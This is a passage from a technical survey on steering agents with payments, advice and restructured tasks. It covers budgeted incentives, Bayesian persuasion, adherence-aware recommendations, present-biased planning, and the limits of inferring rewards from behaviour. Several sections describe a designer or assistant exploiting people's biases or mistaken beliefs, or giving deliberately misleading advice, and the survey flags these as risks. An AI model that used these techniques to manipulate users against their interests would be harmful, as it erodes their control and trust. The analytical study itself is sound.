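Yu and Ho then choose how often each state and action should occur. Let $\phi(s,a,t)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at time $t$ and takes action $a$. The designer solves

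$$\max_{\phi\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a,t}R_p(s,a)\,\phi(s,a,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a,t}c(s,a,t)\,\phi(s,a,t)\le B,$$

$$\sum_a\phi(s,a,t+1)=\sum_{s',a}P(s|s',a)\,\phi(s',a,t),\qquad \sum_a\phi(s,a,0)=p_0(s).$$

The first constraint is the budget. The others keep the probabilities consistent with the environment's transitions and the distribution $p_0$ of starting states. Because the prices are fixed numbers, the objective and constraints are linear in $\phi$, and standard solvers can handle large cases. A grid of 100 squares with four actions and 20 time steps has only 8,000 variables. To carry out the solution, the designer induces action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ with probability $\phi(s,a,t)/\sum_{a'}\phi(s,a',t)$.

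Suppose she has a budget of 1.5 for the short-sighted agent at the fork. If the agent goes Right with probability $x$, she expects to spend $3x$ and to receive $3+7x$. The best she can afford is $x=0.5$, for an average payoff of 6.5. She achieves this by tossing a coin and offering 3 if it lands heads. With the same budget for reward modification, she could not change the agent's choice and would get 3.

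The problem is still NP-hard if she must choose one action for each state and time. Randomising makes it easy, as the knapsack example from the previous section shows. The budget there was 10, and the three items required 6, 5 and 5 and were worth 10, 8 and 8. The best fixed choice was worth 16. If she may randomise, she can always buy the first item and buy one of the others 80% of the time, which is worth 16.4 and costs 10 on average.

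But she then spends 11 four times out of five. She keeps to the budget only on average, which suits a retailer with thousands of shoppers better than someone with exactly 10 dollars and one person to pay. However, Yu and Ho show that she can find an optimal solution that rarely requires her to randomise.

### When the price is wrong

Yu and Ho assume, as does *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that an agent offered exactly the gap does what the designer wants. As with reward modification, a tiny extra payment ensures that the agent does so.

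She also has to know the bias. If she believes $k=2$ but it is really 3, the agent values Right at about 1.43 and turns down her offer of 1. She loses the prize but keeps her money, because she pays only for actions the agent takes. If $k$ is really 1, the agent values Right at 3.33 and would have gone there anyway, so her payment of 1 changes nothing.

The assumption that the agent never comes to expect payments is harder to defend. A shopper who has received a coupon on every visit will expect one on the next. For a rational agent, this expectation does not matter if the payments are exact, as in Ben-Porat and colleagues' trees, because exact payments leave the agent no better off.

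With a present-biased agent, however, a payment expected at the fork can change an earlier choice. One step before the fork, expecting a payment of 1 there raises the hyperbolic agent's value of continuing from 1.43 to 1.76, just as an added reward did in the previous section. Suppose the agent could instead leave at that point for an immediate reward of 1.6. It would leave if it expected no payment at the fork, but continue if it expected the payment. If the designer wanted it to leave, she would now have to pay it 0.16 to do so, when before she had to pay nothing, and her price list does not include this payment.

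Overpaying can lead even a rational agent to choose a path that is worse for the designer. Suppose the designer mistakes a patient agent for a short-sighted one and regularly pays it 3 to go Right. The fork is then worth 13 to the agent instead of 10. If another path gives both of them 12, the agent will still choose the fork, and the designer will get 10 instead of 12 and also pay the 3.

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption and model a rational agent that takes future payments into account. The designer sees only the outcomes of the agent's actions, so she pays based on outcomes. She subtracts these payments from her own reward instead of keeping to a budget. They look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan is a best reply to the other's from every state onward. Their algorithm alternates between finding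 the agent's best response to the current payments and finding the designer's best payments given how the agent responds. For a task with $T$ steps, it needs at most $T+1$ rounds.

An agent can also anticipate payments correctly but be wrong about the world. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) give the agent mistaken transition probabilities and let the designer pay according to which state comes next. The designer works backwards from the last step, solving a linear program for each action. Each program minimises the expected cost of the payments under the true probabilities, while keeping them large enough that the agent, given its beliefs, will choose that action.

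The designer can profit from the agent's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the agent needs an extra 3 to choose the action she wants, and she can attach a payment to an event that follows only that action. If the agent thinks the event has a 60% chance and the real chance is 30%, a promise of 5 is worth 3 to the agent and costs her 1.5 on average. In small random environments, Yılmaz and colleagues found that, overall, the designer promised more, paid less and came out ahead compared with when the agent had correct beliefs, while the agent received less than it expected.

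### When a rational agent follows a suggestion

As the first section explained, a suggestion has to carry information to change a single rational agent's mind. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, study a designer who has such information, for instance a navigation app that knows the traffic. In each state, chance picks a parameter $\omega$ that affects the rewards, and only the designer sees it. She announces beforehand a rule $\sigma_s(\omega,a)$, the probability that she recommends action $a$ in state $s$ when the parameter is $\omega$, and she keeps to it. The agent knows the rule and the probability $\mu_s(\omega)$ of each value. If it cares only about its immediate reward, it follows a recommendation of $a$ when, for every other action $a'$,

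$$\sum_{\omega}\mu_s(\omega)\,\sigma_s(\omega,a)\,\big[R_a(s,\omega,a)-R_a(s,\omega,a')\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

In words, the agent must not lose on average by obeying.

The designer can meet this condition without being fully truthful. Suppose the agent gets 1 from going Right when the road is clear, −1 from going Right when it is blocked, and 0 from going Left. The road is clear on 30% of days, and the designer always wants the agent to go Right. Without advice, the agent never does. If the designer reports the traffic truthfully, the agent goes Right on 30% of days. She does best by recommending Right on every clear day and on three-sevenths of the blocked ones, so that the agent goes Right on 60% of days. Half of these recommendations are bad, but the agent can't do better by ignoring them. If the share of bad ones were any higher, it would ignore them all.

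Gan and colleagues show that a designer can compute the best rule for a myopic agent in polynomial time. Her advice in one state does not affect what she can persuade the agent to do in another, and the conditions for obedience are linear. Sun and Nayyar also obtain linear conditions for their two agents and solve them backwards from the last step.

A far-sighted agent makes the problem much harder, because good advice in one state makes that state more attractive and so affects choices in others. Gan and colleagues prove that even a rough approximation is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee the designer more than a small fraction of the best payoff. That fraction shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of states where she has private information.

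They illustrate the difficulty with a designer who wants the agent to move from a starting state through a middle one to a final one. Her advice in the starting state reveals which of two actions yields a reward that day. A myopic agent follows the advice and goes on to the final state, giving the designer a payoff of 6. A far-sighted agent keeps returning from the middle state to the starting state for more advice, and the designer's payoff is only 4/3. She can prevent this by making most of her advice random, so that it is hardly worth returning for.

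It works better to give honest tips and threaten to stop for good if the agent ever disobeys, which restores the payoff of 6 in this example. In general, the threat gets a far-sighted agent to behave like one that plans ahead but expects no more advice, and for such an agent the best rule is again computable in polynomial time. Yu and Ho make a similar simplification by assuming that the agent expects no more payments. Here the designer doesn't need to assume that the agent expects no more advice, as long as it believes her threat.

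The designer can do better still if her advice depends on what has happened so far. Gan and colleagues prove that remembering a fixed number of past steps does not make the problem easier. In *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) summarise the whole history in one number, the least expected future reward the agent is promised if it keeps following advice. An agent that gave up a good opportunity earlier gets a larger promise, which the designer must honour. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, their algorithm finds advice at least as good for her as the best fully persuasive advice. It runs in polynomial time, provided the agent obeys when disobeying would gain it no more than a small $\varepsilon$.

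### Advice that people follow only sometimes

These agents either follow every suggestion or would have a reason not to, but people are less consistent. Suppose an adviser can recommend a safe route worth 6 or a risky one worth 10, and the risky one is worth nothing unless the traveller also follows the next suggestion. If the traveller follows each suggestion with probability $\theta$, the risky route has an expected value of $10\theta$ once they have set out on it, so it is the better advice only if $\theta$ is above 0.6. The chance that they ignore the first suggestion doesn't affect this comparison, because they would then take their usual route whatever the adviser recommended.

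If the safe route is also their usual one, recommending the risky route gives them $10\theta^2+6(1-\theta)$ on average. At $\theta=1$ this is 10, but at $\theta=0.3$ it is 5.1, less than the 6 they would get with no advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that such a loss can be arbitrarily large at any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1. The loss arises when good advice leads people into situations they would normally avoid and handle badly on their own. Their example is a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

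The remedy is straightforward if the designer knows $\theta$ and what the person usually does. She replaces the original decision process with one in which every recommendation is already diluted:

$$P'(s'|s,a)=\theta P(s'|s,a)+(1-\theta)P(s'|s,\pi_{\text{base}}(s)),$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the person's usual policy. She does the same to the rewards and solves the result like any other MDP. The recommendations she gets never leave the person worse off than their usual policy, and they do at least as well when $\theta$ is higher. They change only at certain thresholds, like the 0.6 above. Near $\theta=1$ she can ignore the problem altogether, and the same is true at any $\theta$ when actions affect only the immediate reward.

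Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested this on a standard machine-repair problem. When the operator's habit was never to repair, the ordinary optimal advice remained the best for $\theta$ of 0.88 or more. Below that, it could lose up to 13.34% of the achievable return. When the operator at least repaired the machine once it had broken, the loss never exceeded about 4%, so a person's habits can matter as much as how often they follow advice.

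The average adherence rate is not always enough to choose the best suggestions. The method is correct if the person decides afresh at each step whether to follow the suggestion, and also if an adversary may choose any adherence between $\theta$ and 1. But suppose half of all travellers follow every suggestion and the other half follow none. The average is 0.5, yet anyone who takes the risky route will also follow the next suggestion. Recommending the risky route therefore gives 8 on average, against 6 for the safe route, and the method gives the wrong advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open whether their method carries over to random adherence that stays the same over time.

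The designer may also have to learn $\theta$ as she goes. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that do this and can limit advice to critical moments. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for responses between obeying advice and ignoring it. A driver told to accelerate at a certain rate may choose another rate, with probabilities that depend on the advice and the situation. If drivers reliably accelerate a little less than advised, the best advice is a rate slightly higher than the one the designer wants.

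In several models from 2026, adherence depends on the advice itself. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026), a worker follows a recommendation to rest or drink water with a probability equal to their current trust in the system. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) makes compliance depend on how well recent recommendations turned out. Too much advice can also wear people out. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models this with an "engagement state" that both recommendations and the effort of following them can reduce.

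In these models, an adviser chooses a suggestion partly for its effect on how the agent responds to later ones. An adviser whose traveller has $\theta=0.5$ might recommend the safe route for some weeks, because a good record could raise $\theta$ above 0.6 and make the risky route worth recommending.

But higher adherence is not always good for the person. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses nearly the same mixture of advice and habit as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, but lets reliance grow with use and fade with disuse. In its example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot find the way alone. An adviser also now has to allow for clients who combine its recommendation with one from their own AI, according to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026).

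### Suggestions as evidence

An agent can also treat a suggestion as evidence and decide for itself. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, take the idea from aviation. A controller recommends a left turn to a pilot who knows there is an aircraft to the left. The pilot considers what would make the turn sensible, such as high ground ahead, rather than simply obeying or refusing.

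The agent can't see the full state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. It assumes that the adviser shares its goal and, with probability $q$, recommends what the agent would do if it knew the state. Otherwise the adviser picks one of the other actions at random. When the agent receives a suggestion, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. A second version replaces $q$ with softmax choice, so that the adviser recommends very bad actions less often than slightly bad ones.

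Suppose a patient agent at the fork believes there is only a 20% chance that the prize of 10 exists. Right is then worth 2 to it and Left is worth 3. If someone suggests Right and $q=0.9$, the agent raises its estimate to 69%, so Right is worth 6.9 and it goes Right. With $q=0.6$ the estimate rises only to 27%, and it still goes Left. The agent follows the suggestion only if $q$ is above about 0.63. To an observer this would look like partial adherence, but each time the agent is choosing the option it believes is worth more.

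An agent that updates its beliefs after each suggestion needs fewer suggestions than one that simply obeys, because each one changes what it believes. In one of Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulations, a robot had to find out which rocks were worth sampling. It scored 10.1 alone and 16.9 when it obeyed an all-knowing adviser, with 8.4 corrections per run. When it used the suggestions to update its beliefs instead, it scored 16.4 with 2.8 corrections. Agents that updated their beliefs still did better than unassisted ones when more than half of the suggestions were random. They have no protection against a malicious adviser, since they assume the advice is good and infer what state of the world would make it so.

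### Working out why the agent refuses

The adviser can learn from the exchange as well. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, study an assistant that knows neither the agent's rewards nor its biases at the start. In their model, the agent first picks an action $a$ by softmax choice. It then compares this with the assistant's suggestion $a'$ and switches with probability

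$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(Q(a')-Q(a))}}.$$

The values here are the agent's own perceived values, which is why it may refuse good advice.

At the fork with $\beta=1$ for both choices, suggesting Right raises the hyperbolic agent's chance of going Right from 27% to 47%, but raises the chance for the short-sighted agent with $\tau=1$ only from 5% to 9%. A suggestion makes the agent consider an option a second time, so it has little effect if the option still looks bad to the agent.

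The assistant learns about the agent from each response. If it suggests Right and the agent refuses, the agent is very unlikely to be a patient one who wants the prize. But a patient agent who values the prize at only 2 would refuse exactly as often as the hyperbolic one. The assistant therefore keeps probabilities over combinations of rewards and biases. When it plans its advice, it also takes into account that a suggestion is more informative if different agents would respond to it differently.

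De Peuter and Kaski tested this on simulated agents. In one task, agents chose sights for a day trip, and about half the agents refused to consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Assistants that inferred whether an agent had this bias soon did better than those that assumed every agent had it or that none did. In the other task, agents managed a stock of three products and misjudged demand. They scored 123.7 alone and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that watched for a while and then took over scored 165.6, and one that knew the true rewards and made all the decisions scored 187.6.

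Advice probably did better than taking over because the agent could reject the assistant's mistakes. That safeguard fails if a bias makes the agent accept bad advice. The assistant also had a correct model of how the simulated agents made decisions, apart from their unknown rewards and biases, and De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong. They warn that an assistant could use an accurate model to exploit a person's biases and weaken their control.

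## Theory: keeping a present-biased agent on a long task

Many tasks bring a reward only after a long series of steps, and a present-biased agent can start one and give up halfway. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) presents a model that a designer can use to work out where the agent will give up and what would keep it going.

### The task graph

They represent a task as a graph, a network of points joined by arrows. Each point is a stage of the work, and each arrow is a step with a cost. No series of arrows leads back to an earlier stage. The agent collects a reward $r$ if it reaches the goal. At every stage it considers all the routes to the goal, and a route whose steps cost $c_1,c_2,\dots,c_m$ has a perceived cost of

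$$c_1+b\,(c_2+\dots+c_m).$$

The bias factor $b$ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with $b=1$ has no bias. Most papers write it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ of softmax choice. The agent takes the first step of the route with the lowest perceived cost and then reconsiders. It quits if that cost is more than $br$. It gives everything after the current step the same weight, whereas in hyperbolic discounting the weight keeps falling with delay. The agent is naive, meaning it does not expect to change its mind.

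Suppose $b=1/2$ and a task has two steps, costing 1 and then 4, with a reward of 7 at the end. At the start, the agent compares a perceived cost of $1+2=3$ with a perceived reward of 3.5, so it begins. After the first step, it compares 4 with 3.5 and quits, having incurred a cost of 1 and received no reward. An unbiased agent would have finished and gained 2. A reward of 8 would have kept the biased agent going, because the perceived reward would equal the last step's cost of 4, and in this model the agent continues when the two are equal.

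If the designer can divide the work differently, she may not need a larger reward. With steps that cost 1.75 and 3.25, the total is still 5, but the agent perceives a cost of 3.375 at the start and 3.25 after the first step. Both are below 3.5, so it finishes for the original reward of 7.

Kleinberg and Oren found the best way to divide a task for a population whose bias factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task costs $c$ in total and the designer divides it optimally into $k$ steps, the share of people who finish is

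$$(1-c/r)^{1/k}.$$

When a task costs 75 and has a reward of 100, 25% of people complete it as a single step, and 50% complete it when it is split into steps that cost 25 and then 50. The smaller step comes first because people also count the remaining work when they decide whether to start. Everyone willing to take the first step is also willing to take the second, so no one wastes effort.

### Removing options

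A designer who can neither divide the work nor raise the reward may still be able to remove some of the agent's options. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gives the example of a child whose family promises her 1 euro for washing the car. The car gets dirtier, so washing it on day $i$ costs her $i/50$. With $b=1/3$, washing it tomorrow always looks better than washing it today. On day 50, washing it tomorrow seems to cost 0.34 and the reward seems worth only 0.33, so she gives up.

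A deadline on day 16 solves the problem. She still waits until then, but she washes the car that day, at a cost of 0.32, because she can't put it off any longer. A larger reward works less well, because she would still wait until the last possible day. If that were day 100, washing the car would cost her 2 and the family would have to offer 6 euros.

Delay can raise the total cost far more than this. Suppose $b=1/2$, waiting is free, and the cost of finishing rises by 90% a day. Waiting one more day always looks slightly better, because half of 1.9 is less than 1. If the agent must eventually finish and waits ten days, its cost is about 613 times the original. Kleinberg and Oren proved that whenever the waste grows exponentially with the number of stages, the graph must contain a long chain like this one, in which each stage has its own route to the goal. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014)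 showed in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* that if the graph has no such chain of $k$ stages, the agent's cost is at most $b^{2-k}$ times the lowest possible. For $b=1/2$ and $k=5$, that limit is eight times the lowest possible cost.

The waste can also depend on how the agent breaks ties. Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021), in *Inconsistent Planning*, describe a reviewer with $b=1/2$ whose reviews cost 6 to write and who loses 3 for each day of delay. Every day, writing them now and writing them tomorrow both have a perceived cost of 6. The total cost is 6 if the reviewer writes the reviews on Monday and 18 if they wait until Friday.

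It might seem that the designer should pick one good route and remove everything else. However, sometimes no single route works. Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, describe a student with $b=1/3$ who can earn a reward of 59, which seems worth about 19.7, by completing a five-day course. Two of the possible routes are:

| Route | Cost of each day | Perceived cost at the start | Perceived cost after day 1 |
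|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 6, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 19.3 | 20 |
| Some work postponed | 6, 6, 10, 16, 10 | 20 | 18 |

The student starts but quits after a day if only the first route is available, and never starts if only the second is. With both, they plan to work steadily, switch to the second route after a day and finish. In the original example, a third route tempts them to postpone even more work, until the last day requires 21 units of effort and they give up. The designer should remove that route and keep the other two, although the student never completes the first.

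### How hard it is to find the right options

A motivating subgraph is the part of a task graph left after the designer removes some options so that the agent reaches the goal. Tang and colleagues, and independently Albers and Kraft, proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a designer can quickly check any proposed subgraph by working out what the agent would do.

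Albers and Kraft's proof of hardness uses options that must have exactly the right cost, like the student's plan to work steadily. Their agent has to follow a main road, which it does only if it always believes that a shortcut lies just ahead. The agent quits if the cost of the next shortcut looks too high, but if the cost is too low, it takes the shortcut and later meets a step that it refuses. The shortcuts run through a given network, and they can all have the right cost only if the designer can connect certain pairs of points by routes that never meet. Finding such routes is an NP-complete problem.

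Fomin and Strømme asked when the problem becomes hard. If the designer wants a single route with no choices, she can find the best one in time proportional to the size of the graph. If she allows even one fork, the problem is NP-complete. Their proof is a reduction from subset sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. In the graph they construct, the total cost of the route not taken must hit a target almost exactly, which requires extremely precise costs. If the costs are small whole numbers and the number of forks is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

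A designer can also settle for a reward that is larger than necessary. Albers and Kraft's approximation algorithm leaves the agent a single route, which it chooses by one of two rules:

- The cheapest route has some total cost $d$. No graph works with a reward below $d$, because the perceived cost at the start is at least $bd$. A reward of $d/b$ is enough on this route, since the perceived cost never exceeds $d$. The designer therefore offers at most $1/b$ times the smallest possible reward.
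- The other rule makes the most expensive step as cheap as possible. If that step costs $c$, the designer needs a reward of at least $c/b$ whatever she does. In a graph with $n$ points, the route has fewer than $n$ steps, none of which costs more than $c$, so a reward of $c/b+nc$ is enough. This is at most $1+bn$ times the smallest possible reward.

Using the first rule when $b$ is above $1/\sqrt n$ and the second otherwise guarantees a factor of $1+\sqrt n$. Albers and Kraft also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of $\sqrt n/4$ or less, unless P equals NP. For a graph with 10,000 points, these factors are 101 and 25.

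The second result concerns agents with an extreme bias, so it is less bad for designers than it sounds. In the proof, $b$ shrinks as the graph grows and is about 0.01 at 10,000 points. For an agent with $b=1/2$, the route with the least total effort needs at most twice the smallest possible reward, however large the graph is. Finding the exact minimum reward is still NP-hard for such an agent.

### Rewards along the way

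The designer can also place rewards at intermediate stages instead of removing options. On a task with only one route, this has no advantage over a single reward at the goal, because a reward at the goal motivates the agent at every step, while an intermediate reward stops motivating it once collected. But on a task with several routes, the designer can use intermediate rewards to make one route more attractive than another.

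The designer can even motivate the agent with a reward that is never paid. In another of Albers and Kraft's examples, the family wants only the car washed, which now costs the child 1. They offer her 10 euros if she washes it and then also cleans her room, which costs 6. With $b=1/3$, the whole plan has a perceived cost of $1+2=3$ and a perceived reward of 3.33, so she washes the car. Cleaning the room then costs her 6 for a reward that still seems worth only 3.33, so she stops, and the family gets a clean car without paying. If the family could only remove options and pay when the car was clean, it would have to offer at least 3 euros.

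Finding the best places for rewards is also NP-hard. Albers and Kraft count only the rewards that the agent collects, and they prove that the problem is NP-complete even when the budget is zero. Approximating the smallest budget within any factor is therefore NP-hard too. Any multiple of zero is zero, so an approximation algorithm would have to recognise every case in which a budget of zero is enough.

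The proof uses set packing, the problem of choosing $k$ sets from a list so that no two share an element. The agent climbs $k$ levels, and at each level it passes a point that represents one set. The designer places a reward beside the next point to draw the agent upward, but when the agent reaches that point, the last step to the reward no longer seems worthwhile. If two of the chosen sets overlap, a side path leads from the later point back to the earlier reward, and the agent takes it. The designer can therefore get the agent to the goal for free only if the chosen sets have no elements in common.

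Tang and colleagues instead count every reward the designer places, whether or not the agent collects it. They prove that the problem is NP-hard in each of three versions: when all rewards must be positive, when negative rewards are also allowed, and when every reward must lie on the route the agent takes.

### Is it exploitation?

The last of these rules would prevent the family's trick. Kleinberg and Oren had already warned that a designer could motivate an agent with rewards it will never claim, which they called "exploitive". The family would pay if the child cleaned her room, so it isn't lying, but it makes the offer because it expects her to stop before she earns anything. A sophisticated agent would foresee this and refuse to start.

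Kleinberg and Oren also describe a more sympathetic case. Someone takes up the violin hoping to become a concert violinist, later finds that too much work, and carries on as an amateur who values what they have learned. The violinist also started because of a plan they were never going to carry out, but gained from what they did instead, whereas the child only lost by starting.

Requiring the agent to collect every reward doesn't stop it from being misled in other ways. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (Belova, 2024) studies a designer who adds or removes options so that the agent completes certain tasks she cares about. In an example from *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, a team lead wants an engineer with $b=1/2$ to test a product thoroughly before release. The reward of 36 seems worth only 18 to the engineer, who would therefore refuse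 the direct route through the tests, which has a perceived cost of 20. The engineer prefers a shortcut that avoids the tests.

The team lead removes the shortcut, which leaves an easier plan with steps of 10, 8 and 8 and a perceived cost of exactly 18. She also adds a way to get from the first stage of that plan to the tests. The engineer starts the easier plan and completes the first step. Continuing now has a perceived cost of 12, compared with 11 for switching to the tests, so the engineer switches and finishes. The work costs 31 in total instead of the planned 26. The engineer would have rejected this route at the start, but still gains 5 overall.

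Finding the fewest such changes is NP-hard even on graphs that are close to being trees. It becomes manageable if the graph is tree-like and its routes have few different total costs. The second condition could be realistic if costs are in whole hours, since a task with at most 20 steps of up to 8 hours each has at most 161 different totals.

### When the designer does not know the bias

So far we have assumed that the designer knows $b$ exactly, but a small error in $b$ can matter a great deal. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) describes two runners who train for two weeks before a race and get a reward of 27 for finishing it. Routine A costs 1 each week, and the race then costs 13. Routine B costs 3 in the first week and 9 in the second, but the race then costs only 1. If a runner switches routines, the race costs 16.

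A runner with $b$ slightly below 1/2 chooses A both times and finishes. A runner with $b$ slightly above 1/2 starts with B, switches to A when the hard week arrives, and gives up before the race, so the less biased runner does worse. A fee of 0.5 for switching from B to A keeps the less biased runner on B and has no effect on the other, so both finish without paying it.

Penalty fees are at least as powerful as removing options, because a large enough fee has the same effect. They are also easier to choose well. Albers and Kraft give a polynomial-time algorithm for a designer who knows only a range that contains $b$. She assumes the strongest bias in the range and finds the route that minimizes the highest perceived cost. Wherever the agent might leave that route, she sets either a prohibitive fee or one equal to the cost of the most expensive step on the detour. An agent willing to pay the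 second kind of fee will not give up later on the detour.

These fees at most double the perceived cost of any step on the chosen route, so the designer needs at most twice the reward that the strongest bias would require if she knew it exactly. This 2-approximation holds for any graph and any range of biases. On some graphs, a designer who doesn't know the bias must offer about 10% more than one who does.

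If the bias can change from step to step, the guaranteed factor is one plus the ratio of the largest possible $b$ to the smallest. For an agent whose $b$ varies between 0.4 and 0.8, the factor is 3. In the special case where the agent may also lose its bias altogether at any step, the designer can compute the best fees in polynomial time.

All this assumes that the designer can charge fees. A coach might be able to, but a website can't, because its users can leave.

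### What the hardness results assume

The NP-hardness proofs need no unproved assumption. They rule out a polynomial-time method if P differs from NP, which remains an open question. The same assumption is enough to prove the $\sqrt n/4$ bound and to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest reward budget or guarantee fees within a factor of 1.08192 of the best.

None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the 3-SAT algorithms that refuted it in October 2026 do not affect them. Tang and colleagues' proofs reduce from 3-SAT, but they assume only that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, and the new algorithms do not run in polynomial time.

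Two other results need stronger assumptions. When the bias varies, Albers and Kraft show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee fees within a constant factor of the best unless NP equals ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve without error and quickly on average. Fomin and Strømme show that, if the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of forks, even when costs are small whole numbers. The two classes may still differ, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would have implied that they do, removes one reason to believe it.

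## Theory: what behaviour alone reveals about rewards and biases

Most of the methods so far need the agent's rewards and bias as inputs. A designer seldom knows either, but may have a record of what the agent has done. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain this record, but a bias may explain the same behaviour.

### One choice, three explanations

Suppose a designer sees an agent go Left at the fork from the earlier sections. Left gives 3 at once, and Right gives 0, 0 and then a prize. She doesn't know how much the agent values the prize. At least three kinds of agent would go Left:

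| Agent | Value of the prize | Right seems worth | Reward needed on Right's first step | Reward needed on the last step | Long-run gain from going Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, τ = 1 | 10 | 0 | 3 | no amount works | 7 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Patient | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A designer who increases the prize by slightly more than 1 unit would change only the patient agent's choice, and that agent was right to go Left. To help, she should get the first two agents to go Right and leave the third alone.

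Watching the same fork for longer helps only a little. Under softmax choice with $\beta=1$, the short-sighted agent goes Left 95% of the time, and the other two each go Left 73% of the time. A designer who knows $\beta$ could therefore identify the short-sighted agent from a long record of its choices, but could never tell the other two apart this way.

For one purpose she doesn't need to separate them. Softmax choice implies

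$$\log\frac{P(\text{Left})}{P(\text{Right})}=\beta\,\big[Q(\text{Left})-Q(\text{Right})\big],$$

so if she knows $\beta$, the frequencies give her the gap in perceived value, which is the price of an action nudge. A payment of 1 at the moment of choice closes the gap for both agents. What she can't tell is whether she is correcting a mistake or paying someone to act against their own interests.

She learns more if she can change the fork. If the prize came one step sooner, the short-sighted and hyperbolic agents would go Right and the patient one would still go Left. If Left gave only 1.5 and the prize stayed where it was, the hyperbolic and patient agents would go Right and the short-sighted one would not. Without noise, these two tests separate the three agents. But other agents could respond to both tests exactly as the hyperbolic agent does, such as one that discounts consistently with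 $\gamma=0.45$ and values the prize at 10.

### The impossibility result

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no number of tests can reveal an agent's reward function if its biases could be anything. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$, meaning what it would do in every situation. The agent has a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases. The observer looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

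The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the rewards are. Each such pair fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. A helper therefore can't protect itself by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

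Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and it follows its policy out of fixed habit.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
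- The agent gets −1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program that produces a planner and a reward function will also produce the policy if it is given one more short instruction, to run the planner on the rewards. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it is almost as simple as an explanation can be.

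Favouring simple explanations also fails to rule out rewards with the wrong sign. The patient agent in the table values Left at 3 and Right at 2 and picks the better one. An agent that values them at −3 and −2 and always picks the worse one behaves identically, and describing it takes only slightly more code. An assistant that accepted this second explanation would work towards the outcomes the patient agent likes least.

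Armstrong and Mindermann complete their case against simplicity by arguing that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is longer than the absurd ones. They do not prove this, but they offer as evidence that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind. Even if this part of the argument failed, reversing the signs in the sensible explanation would still produce one that is about as simple.

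### What the result assumes, and how people reply

The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann require a language in which basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list, are short. They also consider measures that count a program's running time, and limits on the complexity of only the planner or only the rewards, but absurd explanations remain possible under all of these.

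Two explanations of a person's behaviour can make identical predictions and still not be equally good, because a helper acts on the preferences it infers. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post to the paper, contrasts this with physics, where two theories that always agree are equally good because nothing practical depends on choosing between them. Choosing the right explanation matters to an assistant that wants to give people what they value, even though a retailer who only wants to predict sales can ignore the problem.

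Behavioural scientists can also dismiss the absurd explanations as uninformative. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that any policy is optimal for some cost function, but such a function need not explain anything. They treat models of the agent as hypotheses and compare how well each one fits. They also simulate data from each model to check that their methods recover the right model and parameters. This is good practice, but researchers can only choose among the models they list, and leaving out "always picks the worst option" is already an assumption about the agent.

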